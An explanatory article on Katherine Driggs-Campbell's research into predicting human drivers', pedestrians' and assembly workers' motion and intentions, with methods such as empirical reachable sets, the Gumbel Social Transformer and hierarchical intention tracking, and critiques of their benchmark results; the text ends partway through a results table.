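# Katherine Driggs-Campbell's work on predicting human motion and intention for safe interaction

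## What a machine has to infer about the people around it

Katherine Driggs-Campbell runs the Human-Centered Autonomy Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where she and her students work on robots and automated cars that share space with people. Such a machine can measure where a person is, but it has to infer what the person will do next, and it usually has to commit to a movement before it finds out. Much of the lab's research is about making those inferences good enough to act on safely.

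According to her November 2025 CV, Driggs-Campbell finished her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2017, advised by Ruzena Bajcsy. She then spent a year and a half as a postdoctoral researcher in Mykel Kochenderfer's Intelligent Systems Laboratory at Stanford. She joined the Illinois faculty in 2019 and became an associate professor in 2025.

Her doctoral students led the lab's best-known work on inference. Zhe Huang is first author of the paper on the Gumbel Social Transformer (GST), a neural network that predicts pedestrians' paths. The Human-Centered Autonomy Lab's *Publications* page lists Huang and Ye-Ji Mun as joint first authors of the paper on Hierarchical Intention Tracking (HIT), a method for tracking what a worker wants during assembly with a robot. Shuijing Liu led the work on inferring a driver's style at an intersection.

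### The case for modelling people

Driggs-Campbell set out her basic argument in her doctoral thesis, *Tools for Trustworthy Autonomy* (2017). Automated cars will not replace human drivers immediately. In the meantime, some cars will share control with the driver, and fully automated cars will have to drive among people. In both cases the software needs a model of the human driver, and she wanted that model to be both accurate and precise. Her early results show a tradeoff between the two.

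In October 2017, a few months into her Stanford post, Driggs-Campbell appeared on the TWIML AI podcast episode *Modeling Human Drivers for Autonomous Vehicles with Katie Driggs-Campbell* (2017) and discussed how she collects training data and how social nuances affect self-driving cars. In a March 2019 talk, *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Driggs-Campbell (2019) argued that people tend to defy expected behaviour and do not fit many of the standard assumptions of robotics. Two such assumptions are that a person's next action depends only on the present situation and that deviations from the expected path follow a known statistical distribution.

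In February 2022, Driggs-Campbell won a CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for young faculty, worth $500,000 over five years. The university's article on the award, *Driggs-Campbell earns NSF CAREER research funding to enhance collaborative robotics* (Schmitt, 2022), quotes her as saying that people have an intuition about where others will move, and that she wants robots to have it too. She named farming, manufacturing and transport as possible uses, and said it was very important to her group to evaluate its research on real robots.

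She also told Schmitt that the aim was to "balance efficiency and safety". Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a robot that stops whenever anybody comes near will rarely hit a person, but such a robot also makes little progress. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Better predictions of what people will do let the robot keep moving without taking more risk.

Driggs-Campbell has promised different degrees of certainty on different occasions. In Schmitt's account, she spoke of guaranteeing reliable performance even when people behave erratically. In the abstract of an October 2020 talk, *Insights from Inference and Prediction for Safe Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Driggs-Campbell (2020) wrote more cautiously that her methods produce safe interactions "sometimes with guarantees". The hedge is fair because a guarantee about a machine near people depends on assumptions about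 what those people can or will do. In her main doctoral method, she tried to get such assumptions from data.

### The empirical reachable set

Drivers vary, so a real driver has a negligible chance of following a single predicted path exactly. Predicting one path is still the obvious approach, and a planner can use that path directly because everything off it counts as free road.

At the opposite extreme, control engineers use the forward reachable set, which is the full set of states a vehicle could reach within a given time, whatever the driver does with the wheel and pedals. If the model of the car and the limits on its inputs are right, the car cannot end up outside the set, so a system that keeps clear of it is provably safe. Volvo's City Safety braking system works on this principle. Below 35 miles per hour, it calculates where the car could be during the next half second and checks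 whether a detected object is inside that region. At higher speeds, the region becomes so large that the system would intervene constantly.

The empirical reachable set lies between these extremes. In *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017) built it from recordings of real people driving. They looked for the smallest region Δ that contains at least a chosen share α of the recorded trajectories. In symbols, they minimised λ(Δ) subject to P(Δ) ≥ α, where λ(Δ) is the region's size and P(Δ) is the fraction of recorded trajectories that stay inside it.

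The method first shifts all the trajectories to a common starting point and encloses them between an upper and a lower boundary. Each trajectory gets a yes-or-no variable for whether it has to fit between the two. An optimisation program then drops the trajectories whose removal shrinks the region most, keeping only the required share. With 100 trajectories and four to drop, this took 0.041 seconds, compared with 311 seconds for trying every combination. The method doesn't assume a bell curve or any other distribution, which partly addresses the complaint about standard assumptions.

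The machine has to infer roughly what the driver is trying to do. A single predicted region covering both staying in a lane and leaving it would be too wide to be useful, so the researchers computed a separate region for each. They used the drivers' turn signals to mark when a lane change began, then trained a classifier to recognise that moment from the surrounding traffic.

For the test, ten people drove on a simulated two-lane road with up to three other vehicles and produced 1,000 sample lane changes. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues defined accuracy as the share of validation trajectories that stayed inside the predicted region. Precision measured how much smaller that region was than a generic reachable set for a car at the same speed. A score of 0 meant it was no smaller, and 1 meant it had shrunk to a single path.

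| Share of recorded trajectories kept (α) | Lane keeping: accuracy | Lane keeping: precision | Lane changing: accuracy | Lane changing: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging for lane keeping, where a region about a third the size of the generic one held 98% of the trajectories. The results for lane changes were much worse. Even with every recorded example kept, the region was only 11% smaller than the generic one, and 16% of the validation trajectories still left it.

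The second row matters more for safety. A region fitted to hold 90% of the recorded trajectories held only 72% of the validation trajectories for lane keeping and 68% for lane changing. So α describes the data already collected, and a designer cannot treat it as the probability that the next driver will stay inside the region. Many of the misses in lane keeping were small, with a cumulative error of 0.17 metres at that setting, but the error for lane changing was 1.49 metres. On an older research page, Driggs-Campbell wrote that the approach predicts driving over long horizons "with very high accuracy". That description fits the lane-keeping result with all the data kept, but few of the other results in the table.

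Another weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the program discards trajectories with extreme steering first, because it minimises area and sideways movement adds most to the area. This is a problem for a safety measure, since a sudden swerve is one of the things a collision-avoidance system most needs to expect. The region is best understood as an estimate of where drivers usually go. A controller that avoids it can intervene less often than one built on the full reachable set, but it loses the proof of safety.

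### Path, intention and trait

Splitting the data into lane keeping and lane changing already introduced the driver's purpose, which no sensor can measure. Driggs-Campbell's later work focuses much more on such hidden quantities, and it helps to distinguish them.

Suppose an automated car is waiting to turn out of a side street, and a delivery van on the main road slows as it approaches. The car needs to know where the van will be at each moment of the next few seconds. Estimating that from the van's positions so far is called trajectory prediction. The van's driver may be slowing to turn into the side street or to let the car out. Either would be an intention, which can change within a second if a cyclist appears. The car also has to infer the driver's traits, such as a habit of leaving room for others or of closing the gap, which stay the same as the van approaches the junction.

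*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) surveys 200 driver models and distinguishes drivers' intentions from their traits. A later version, with Raunak Bhattacharyya and Juanran Wang as additional authors, appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in 2025. The survey gives each driver a physical state, such as position and velocity, and an internal state, which includes the driver's goals, traits and understanding of the surroundings. The driver's actions follow from the internal state, but other road users observe only the physical state. An intention is what the driver is trying to do, while traits affect how the driver does it. Traits include skill and preferences, as well as fatigue and distraction, which last longer than a manoeuvre but are not permanent.

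Researchers often write a trait down as a few numbers. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another, has five:

- the smallest gap the driver will accept
- the preferred time gap to the car in front
- the greatest acceleration
- the preferred braking rate
- the top speed the driver wants

An aggressive driver in a simulation may simply be one with a smaller gap and a higher desired speed.

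Brown and colleagues compared 107 models that estimate intentions and 45 that estimate traits. They found that intention models most often give a probability for each of a few possible intentions, such as 70% for turning and 30% for going straight. Trait models almost always give a single value. A planner can use the intention probabilities to allow for both possibilities, but a single trait value doesn't indicate how uncertain the estimate is.

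The line between intentions and traits is less firm than the definitions suggest. The survey lists the decision to yield to a merging car among intentions. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*, treat willingness to yield as a consequence of driving style, which they assume stays constant during an encounter. Both approaches are defensible, but they fail in different ways. If yielding is an intention, an autonomous car should keep checking whether the other driver has changed their mind. If it follows from a trait, evidence from earlier in the encounter remains useful, but the car may misjudge a normally patient driver who does not yield this time.

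### From observation to action

In the abstract of her 2022 talk *Inference and Prediction for Safe Interaction*, Driggs-Campbell described inferring hidden states, such as driver traits and pedestrian intent, and combining them with prediction to improve a machine's decisions. This gives a sequence of four steps: observe, infer, predict and act. The lab's three methods all fit this sequence but emphasize different steps. GST takes tracked positions, infers which neighbours matter to each pedestrian and predicts paths, which a separate planner can then use. HIT uses a worker's movements to estimate the probabilities of different intentions, and the robot changes its behaviour accordingly. The driver-trait method infers other drivers' styles from their observed positions, and the car uses these to choose its speed without an explicit forecast of those drivers' paths.

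An error at one stage carries into later stages. If the machine infers the wrong thing about a person, even a sensible rule for choosing actions will produce the wrong action, so a good score at one stage is little evidence that the whole system is safe.

GST and the driver-trait method rely largely on three machine learning techniques. The first two are types of neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training changes those values step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples.

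A single snapshot of a pedestrian shows position but not speed or habits. A **recurrent network** reads a sequence of snapshots in order and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one to the next. At each step it computes h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), where x(t) is the new observation and h(t−1) summarizes everything before it. Plain versions tend to lose early information in long sequences. Two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add gates that control how much of the old summary is kept at each step. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) used an LSTM in *Learning Sparse Interaction Graphs of Partially Detected Pedestrians for Trajectory Prediction*, the GST paper. Liu and colleagues chose the GRU because it needs less computation.

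**Attention** helps a network handle crowds. The network scores each neighbour's relevance, turns the scores into weights and adds up the neighbours' information in those proportions. In the usual form, the weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three neighbours become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The third neighbour still has a small effect, and in a dense crowd many such effects add up. A transformer is a network built mainly from attention steps. A high weight means that a neighbour's data affected the calculation, but it does not by itself show that the pedestrian was looking at that neighbour.

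**Reinforcement learning** produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The designer sets rewards, such as a positive one for crossing a junction and a negative one for a collision, and a program tries actions over many simulated runs. Training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to a higher total reward, r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) and so on. The discount factor γ, normally a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a penalty of 10 five steps ahead counts as about 5.9 now.

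Liu and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning, in which the program has no equations for how other drivers will respond and learns only from the results of its own actions. This suits human behaviour, for which nobody has reliable equations. But the program collides many times during training, so it is trained in simulation, and the finished policy is fitted to how the simulated drivers behave.

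## Predicting pedestrians' paths from the few neighbours who matter

Pedestrians adjust to the people around them, so a program that predicts their paths has to account for the crowd. In their paper on the Gumbel Social Transformer (GST), Huang and colleagues object to two assumptions that earlier programs usually made about crowds.

Programs that predict pedestrians' paths often assume that sensors track everyone all the time. They work on windows of a few seconds, and many leave out anyone who enters a window late or leaves it early. This removes 40.7% of the pedestrians in ETH and UCY, two sets of recordings that researchers commonly use for testing. The remaining pedestrians still walked around the missing ones, so a network trained on this data gets examples of people swerving for no visible reason. GST uses every "partially detected pedestrian", the paper's term for anyone tracked during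 all or part of the window.

The other assumption is that each person pays attention to everyone else in the scene. But someone crossing a busy square reacts to the couple coming straight towards them and ignores most other people. Some earlier programs included only neighbours within a fixed distance, but in a dense crowd that can still be many people.

Huang and colleagues link attending to every neighbour with the freezing robot problem, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues trace in *HiCrowd* (2026) to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause. A planner typically rules out places that people may soon occupy. In a dense crowd, these places can cover every route, so the robot stops, even though real pedestrians would shift a little to let it through. Huang and colleagues argue that a predictor can produce similar behaviour by itself if the network blends too many neighbours into one person's data,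 because it then predicts overcautious movement, such as turning back from a crowd that most people would walk through.

### How GST makes a prediction

GST receives positions 2.5 times a second. It observes eight of them, covering 3.2 seconds, and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds.

At each time step, GST gives every pedestrian a mask, which is 1 if the tracker recorded them at both this step and the previous one and 0 otherwise. It then builds a graph of the people whose mask is 1, so someone who arrives late joins once they have been recorded at two steps in a row. Each person is a node holding their latest displacement, effectively their velocity. A link from one person to another holds the second person's position relative to the first. Links have a direction because one person can react to another without being noticed, as when walking behind them.

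This graph initially links everyone present. The **Edge Gumbel Selector** cuts it down so that each person attends to at most n others, where the designer sets n. For each possible neighbour, it combines both people's velocities with their relative position. It then compares the candidates, since one neighbour can draw attention away from another. This comparison uses n parallel attention units, called heads, each of which picks one neighbour. Two heads can pick the same person, so someone may attend to fewer than n neighbours. Huang and colleagues also added a "ghost agent" whose features are all zero, which a head can pick instead of a real person.

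Simply taking the neighbour with the highest score would make the network hard to train. Training depends on small changes in the network's values producing small changes in its output, and a hard choice stays the same until it suddenly flips. The selector therefore uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax:

w(j) = exp((s(j) + g(j)) / τ) / Σₖ exp((s(k) + g(k)) / τ)

Here s(j) is the score of neighbour j, g(j) is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the sum runs over all candidates k. The noise makes the choice random, but neighbours with higher scores are chosen more often. The temperature τ controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1.

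In an invented example, three neighbours have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and noise of 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. The sums are 2.1, 1.9 and −0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights are about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.005, so the first two neighbours both count. At 0.03, the first neighbour gets more than 99% of the weight. Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0.03 during training, so the network's choices went from soft to nearly hard. GST averages the heads' weights to get the final sparse interaction graph. Nobody labelled who was paying attention to whom in the recordings, so the selector learns only from the errors in the predicted paths.

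The **Node Transformer Encoder** then updates each person's data using the neighbours that the selector kept. The result goes to the **Masked LSTM**, a recurrent network with one change:

h(t+1) = (1 − m(t)) h(t) + m(t) LSTM(v(t), h(t))

Here m(t) is the mask, v(t) is the person's updated data, and h(t) is the network's running summary of their movement. When the mask is 0, the summary does not change, so gaps in tracking do not add false data to it. A final layer converts the summary into a displacement, and adding this to the current position gives the next one.

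After the last real observation, GST treats its own predictions as new positions, builds a new graph from them and repeats this until it has predicted all twelve steps. The links can therefore change during the forecast. In one example from the ZARA1 scene, GST linked two pedestrians in both directions at the end of the observation period, but dropped both links 2.4 seconds later because the pedestrians had walked apart. But a mistake about one person can spread to the predictions for others.

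GST also assumes that anyone who has disappeared by the end of the observation period will not come back. This makes sense for an overhead camera, where people disappear by walking out of the picture. But pillars and other pedestrians can also hide people from a robot's own camera, and GST would make no forecast for them. GST is therefore better suited to people who come into view late than to those who are hidden, who may be the greater danger to a moving robot. Huang and colleagues leave long occlusions to future work.

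### The 2022 benchmark results

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on 80% of the samples from each of the five scenes in ETH and UCY, and tested them on the rest. The average error is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over all twelve steps, and the final error is the distance at the last step. For methods with random outputs, they drew 20 predictions and averaged the errors. They also calculated the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the 20 predictions together give the true path a high probability. The table gives averages over the five scenes for GST and four of its rivals, which date from 2016 to 2020.

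| Method | Average error (m) | Final error (m) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 1.61 | 2.86 | not applicable |
| Social GAN | 0.75 | 1.55 | 9.09 |
| STGAT | 0.66 | 1.38 | 2.47 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.60 | 1.34 | −0.50 |
| GST, probabilistic | 0.60 | 1.20 | −1.98 |
| GST, deterministic | 0.48 | 1.02 | 8.02 to 16.00 in four scenes |

The deterministic version cut the average error by a fifth compared with Trajectron++, the best competing method. Most of that gain came from the ETH scene, where the error fell from 1.40 to 0.96 metres. Both methods had an error of 0.50 metres in UNIV, and their errors differed by a centimetre in ZARA2.

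The deterministic version did badly on likelihood because only its choice of neighbours is random. Its 20 predictions are almost identical, so if the pedestrian goes somewhere else, they give the true path almost no probability. In ZARA1 the predictions did not vary at all, and the researchers could not calculate a likelihood. The probabilistic version draws each displacement from a bell curve, which spreads the predictions out and gave the best likelihood of any method. But it only matched Trajectron++ on average error. Averaging over 20 predictions favours a method that repeats one good prediction, so part of the deterministic version's lead comes from the scoring. The probabilistic version would be better for a planner that must account for other paths a person might take.

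The comparison also gave GST more training data than its rivals. GST trained on partially detected pedestrians as well as those tracked at every step, while the other methods trained only on the fully tracked ones. Every method was scored only on fully tracked pedestrians, but in Huang and colleagues' own comparisons, adding the partially detected ones to the training data improved GST's predictions under most settings of n. The benchmark therefore shows that GST with its extra training data predicted better, but not how much of the gain came from the sparse graph.

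The comparison leaves out *SGCN* (2021), in which Shi, Wang and colleagues had already built a sparse, directed graph of pedestrians. They removed every link whose score fell below a fixed threshold, which lets the number of neighbours vary from person to person, whereas GST caps it at n.

### Where the benchmark stands now

GST's scores cannot be compared with most others on the same recordings, because it splits each scene 80/20 between training and testing. The usual method, which *ViTE* (2025) follows, is to train on four scenes and test on the fifth. GST's split is easier in one respect, because the network was trained on people moving through the same place.

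Most recent papers also use best-of-20 scoring, which counts only the prediction closest to the true path. This gives much lower errors, and *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) acknowledges that it favours methods with varied predictions. It is also lenient for robotics, since a robot does not know in advance which of its 20 predictions will be right.

Under best-of-20 scoring, progress on ETH and UCY has nearly stopped. The comparison in *Socialality Anchors* (2026) includes a 2022 method with an average error of 0.19 metres and a 2024 method with 0.20. *ART* (2026) reports 0.20 metres, compared with 0.21 for most of the other methods it lists. The recordings also include few pedestrians, 1,536 in total according to *MGTraj* (2025).

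Predictors are still less accurate in new surroundings. *ACME* (2026) presents a new dataset for robot navigation among people and uses it to test six predictors from different periods, all trained on ETH and UCY. Their average error was about 0.1 metres higher than on ETH and UCY, but this figure includes many people who were standing still and so were easy to predict. For people who were moving, the average error rose by 0.38 metres and the final error by 0.72 metres. These increases are far larger than the differences between leading methods on ETH and UCY.

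### Sparse attention in simulated crowds

Huang and colleagues also tested GST in simulated scenes where every agent, including one labelled as a robot, moved according to its predictions. In one scene, the robot met eight people walking the other way. With the selector off, attention spread across the whole group and the robot made a U-turn. Turning the selector on largely prevented this. In another scene, six people wandered near the edges while a seventh headed straight for the robot. With n at 16, the robot and the approaching person both made exaggerated movements, but with n at 4, the robot avoided the person smoothly.

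A third scene tested whether including partially detected pedestrians helps. A second person appeared 1.6 seconds after the start and approached the robot and the first person. Both moved aside when GST used everyone, but ignored the newcomer when it used only fully tracked people.

These scenes illustrate the mechanism, but they are individual examples without collision rates. The "robot" also had no separate planner and followed a prediction of how a pedestrian would move. The scenes support the claim that sparse attention prevents overcautious predictions, but they don't show that it solves the freezing robot problem.

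Huang and colleagues then compared values of n on ETH, UCY and four other crowd datasets. Denser crowds tended to need a larger n, and the method's advantage over a fully connected graph shrank. This is a weakness, because robots are most likely to freeze in dense crowds. A robot moving from a quiet corridor into a full lobby would also need to change n, but GST keeps n fixed. The researchers proposed learning the right level of sparsity as a next step.

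### Does better prediction make a better robot?

The group tested GST in a robot navigation system in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They trained the robot with reinforcement learning, penalising it for entering places where people were about to walk. In 500 simulated tests, the robot reached its goal 67% of the time without predictions, 87% when it assumed that people would keep their current velocity, 89% with GST and 90% with perfect knowledge of people's future paths. Prediction clearly helped, but the two-point gap between GST and constant velocity could be due to chance. GST did reduce the share of time the robot spent in people's future paths, from 7.0% to 4.2%.

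GST added so little partly because the simulated people followed ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance rule under which people walk in straight lines unless somebody is near, so assuming constant velocity is often correct. Of eighteen trials with real people, 83% succeeded and the rest ended in collisions with walls.

Zhu and colleagues later compared this navigation system, with GST, against their own. They placed a simulated robot among pedestrians whose movements were based on ETH and UCY. When the pedestrians reacted to the robot, the system succeeded in every test. When they followed their recorded paths regardless, it hardly ever froze, but it succeeded in only 55% of tests and collided in 44%. A simpler planner that assumed constant velocity collided in only 9% of the same tests, but it stopped more often and ran out of time in 15%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the group's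 system, since Zhu and colleagues used it without retraining and converted its commands for a different type of robot.

In *HEIGHT* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2024), the group left out the explicit path predictor and trained a robot on people's current states and the obstacles around it. The robot succeeded in 88% of simulated tests at the crowd density used in training and 78% with 10 to 14 people. Its collisions typically happened when someone suddenly changed direction or when people blocked almost every free path.

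#### Adding a safety margin

In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to measure GST's errors. Conformal prediction takes a high percentile of a predictor's past errors as a safety margin. If 95% of errors are below 0.3 metres, for example, the robot keeps an extra 0.3 metres away from each predicted position. This works if future errors resemble past ones, but people react to the robot, so changing the robot's plan can change the errors.

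Their method deals with this by repeating a loop in which the robot plans using GST's predictions, simulates how people would respond, measures GST's errors in the simulation and plans again with the new margins. The researchers ran 100 simulated tests with ten people, predicting 1.25 seconds ahead. Coverage in the table is the share of predictions in which a person stayed within the margin at all five time steps.

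| Method | Success | Coverage | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA, no prediction | 99% | not applicable | 17.48 |
| Fixed margin, calculated in advance | 99% | 85% | 11.35 |
| Margin adjusted from recent errors | 98% | 91% | 11.66 |
| Simulate and replan, three rounds | 98% | 93% | 11.12 |

The new method gave the best coverage and the shortest time, but it did not reduce collisions, which were already rare. The people in its internal simulation and the people in the tests all followed ORCA, so the robot calibrated itself on the behaviour it would then meet. The researchers expect a larger gap with real pedestrians and have left those trials to future work.

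The paper's safety guarantee applies only if the loop settles on a stable plan and the planner can find a path that respects the margins. In that case, the probability of avoiding everyone is at least 1 − αNT, where α is the allowed failure rate for each prediction, N is the number of people and T is the number of time steps. With the values used in the tests, this is 1 − 0.05 × 10 × 5, or −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee for ten people would need an α of 0.001, which would require wider margins and leave the robot less room to move.

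#### A test with 80 people

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested the link between prediction and navigation with real people. They recruited 80 participants, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse. Two at a time, the participants built towers of blocks in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between the workstations. Each pair did this five times. The robot used the same controller throughout, but its assumptions about people changed:

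- it ignored them
- it assumed they would stand still
- it assumed constant velocity
- it used the Human Scene Transformer, a neural network trained on the ZARA1 recordings
- it used CoHAN, a planner that assumes people and robots cooperate to avoid each other

The constant-velocity model had the lowest average error at both sites, with 1.15 metres in Michigan and 0.93 in Toulouse. The neural network had errors of 1.20 and 1.09 metres, even though it had trained on part of the standard benchmark.

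When prediction error was lower, participants and the team as a whole completed slightly fewer goals per second at both sites. Participants also moved more smoothly, but they did not report less discomfort or a lighter workload. The robot was efficient when it ignored people, but participants found it more uncomfortable than when it used the neural network.

Stratton and colleagues did not test GST, and the predictors they did test were all off by about a metre on average in a very small room. A much more accurate predictor might still help. But their explanation applies to any method judged by average error, because two predictions with the same error can lead to different actions. If a robot underestimates someone's speed, it may try to pass in front of them and end up blocking their way, while an equally large error in another direction may make no difference.

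They also scored how much the robot and the participants each did to prevent collisions. The score is positive for moving to avoid a collision and negative for moving in a way that makes it more direct. The robot scored higher than the participants at both sites. In Michigan, where the robot was smaller, the participants' average was below zero. By contrast, the simulated people in the group's 2025 tests all helped avoid collisions with the robot.

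## Tracking what a co-worker wants during shared assembly

Someone assembling parts changes goals every few seconds, and may want a robot to keep away one moment and help the next. HIT, the lab's intention-tracking method, estimates the person's current goal and whether they want help, mainly from their wrist movements.

Huang, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks*, built the first version of their tracker around a looser variant of a car-factory job. Four female halves of waterproof wire connectors lie in marked squares on a table, with the male halves in a preparation area near the person. The person picks up a male half, aligns it with a female half and moves on. A UR5e robot arm then presses the two together, which takes force but less dexterity. The robot is given the locations of the squares,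 but the person decides the order in which to assemble the connectors.

Presses sometimes fail because the arm pushes in slightly the wrong place or the table shakes a part loose. The researchers also added a small random error to the robot's aim to control how often presses failed. The robot cannot reliably recognise a failure, so the person has to notice it, realign the part and guide the arm by hand to the right spot.

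The robot therefore has two modes. In coexistence mode, it works on its own and steers away from the person's wrist. In cooperation mode, it moves towards the wrist and, after contact, lets the person guide it by hand. Choosing between them is difficult because when a hand reaches towards the arm, the robot should retreat if the person is heading for a nearby part but approach if the person wants to guide it. *Seamless Interaction Design with Coexistence and Cooperation Modes for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which the arm first backed away from the person's hand, then came forward once the estimate of the person's intention had changed.

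### Allowing for a change of goal

Many earlier methods treated a person's intention as a single unknown that stays fixed while evidence accumulates. That assumption fits traits better than intentions, which can change, and the group had already encountered its limits in work with pedestrians.

*Long-term Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction using Mutable Intention Filter and Warp LSTM* (Huang, Hasan and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of people crossing the Informatics Forum in Edinburgh, with 34 squares along the edges as possible destinations. Its filter keeps 340 guesses, called particles, each assigned to one destination. It predicts a path for each particle and gives more weight to those that match how the person actually moved. It then draws a new set of 340 in proportion to the weights. Destinations that fit badly soon have no particles left, and redrawing alone can't bring them back,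 so the filter gives each particle a 1% chance of mutating to a different destination in every round.

In one example, a pedestrian changed destination partway across. Without mutation, the filter had already reduced the probability of the new destination to zero, and it stayed there. With mutation, the filter switched to the new destination soon after the pedestrian turned. Over the whole test set, mutation raised the share of correct estimates from 62.6% to 77.2% when the filter reacted strongly to new evidence, but only from 73.0% to 75.0% when it reacted weakly. These figures also count estimates of the two neighbouring squares as correct.

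In the pedestrian work, a change of destination was an anomaly. In assembly it is routine, so HIT makes it part of the probability model. The method is a Bayesian filter, which repeats two steps. The first predicts how the person's goal may have changed since the last update:

predicted(i) = Σⱼ T(j → i) × previous(j)

The transition rule T gives a probability κ of keeping the same goal and divides the rest equally among the others. With m possible goals, each of the others gets (1 − κ)/(m − 1). The second step updates the prediction with the latest observation:

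new(i) ∝ L(i) × predicted(i)

Here L(i) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed wrist movement if the person were heading for goal i. HIT calculates it by assuming the wrist moves straight towards the goal at its recent average speed, with some random variation. The sign ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to one.

The transition rule helps the filter respond quickly when a worker changes goals. In an invented example, there are five goals, κ is 0.99, and each observation is three times as likely under the true goal as under any other. A worker spends 60 updates on part 1 and then turns to part 2. A filter that treats the intention as fixed puts the odds of part 1 over part 2 at 3⁶⁰ to 1 (about 4 × 10²⁸ to 1) by the time of the switch. Each new observation divides those odds by three, so the filter needs another 60 updates to reach a tie. With the transition rule, the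 probability of part 1 levels off at about 99.5%, leaving roughly 0.13% for each of the other goals. Five updates after the switch, the probability is 54% for part 2 and 44% for part 1.

Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, set κ to 0.99 and update 30 times a second, which assumes that an intention lasts 3.3 seconds on average. That is reasonable for reaching from one part to another, but they use the same value for whether the person wants help. According to the first HIT paper, such higher-level intentions should change less often. With this value, the system detects a request for help quickly, but it is probably also quick to detect one when there is none.

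### From wrist movements to robot modes

HIT arranges the intentions in a tree, with coexistence and cooperation at the top level. Coexistence has five goals under it, which are the four squares and the preparation area. Cooperation has one, failure recovery, whose location moves with the end of the robot arm.

Evidence passes up the tree, so the likelihood of coexistence is the average of its five goals' likelihoods, weighted by how probable each goal was under coexistence. Probabilities then pass down the tree, so the probability of a goal is its probability within its branch multiplied by the probability of that branch.

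For example, suppose part 1 has a probability of 0.8 within the coexistence branch and the other four goals have 0.05 each. A new wrist movement has a likelihood of 0.2 under part 1, 0.1 under each of the other four and 0.54 under failure recovery. The movement's likelihood under coexistence is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.18, a third of its likelihood under cooperation. If coexistence had a probability of 0.9 before the movement, it now has 0.75. Within that branch, part 1 has risen to 0.89, so its overall probability is 0.89 × 0.75, or about 0.67.

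The 2025 system uses thresholds to decide when the robot acts on these probabilities. The robot registers that the person is aligning a part when the probability of that square stays above 0.8 for at least two seconds. It treats the alignment as finished when the probability falls below 0.25, and presses the parts in the order the person aligned them. It starts to approach the person when the probability of cooperation stays above 0.9 for more than half a second. Once the contact force exceeds 20 newtons, the person can guide the arm. When the force stays below 3 newtons for more than 1.5 seconds, the robot presses where the person left the arm.

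These delays don't filter out every hand that is only passing by, so the 2025 version adds a verification tree, which takes over as soon as the robot begins an approach. This tree has the same goals at the bottom, but its top level distinguishes a normal approach from an abnormal one. If the probability that the hand is heading for one of the squares or the preparation area stays above 0.8 for more than a second, the robot cancels the approach and returns to its own work.

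The verification tree uses the same wrist tracking and movement model as the first estimate. It can detect a hand turning away from the robot, but a persistent tracking error could cause errors in both trees. Because of the one-second threshold, the arm may also keep approaching for at least a second after the person has turned away.

### The pilot study

Huang and colleagues first tested HIT with five people, who each did ten trials with HIT and ten with each of two baseline robots. One baseline worked only in coexistence mode. The other worked only in cooperation mode, so the person guided it through every movement and press.

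With HIT, people used an average of 5.71 joules per trial moving the robot, compared with 21.04 joules under constant hand guidance. All the parts were assembled in both conditions. In coexistence mode, an average of 1.2 of the four pairs remained unassembled, even though people adjusted the parts 4.6 times per trial to help the robot.

HIT had no failures at the end because people could guide the arm to the parts it had missed, which the coexistence baseline did not allow. It did not make the robot press more accurately. A button that switched modes would have allowed the same repairs. The group's short 2022 paper describes an existing industrial system with such buttons and presents intention tracking as a more natural replacement. Neither the pilot nor the later study compared intention tracking with buttons.

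Constant hand guidance took 35.2 seconds per trial, compared with 97.2 for HIT. Huang and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because they kept the robot slow whenever it moved on its own near a person. They expected that adjusting its speed to the person's distance would close the gap.

### The 2025 study

The larger study had ten participants, who each did six trials on each of four systems. The researchers excluded trials in which people departed from the procedure, leaving 236. The participants also rated each system from 1 to 5.

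| System | Time (s) | Failures left per trial | Human energy (J) | Physical fatigue | Trust | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence only | 103 | 1.84 | not applicable | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Cooperation only | 64 | 0 | 31.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
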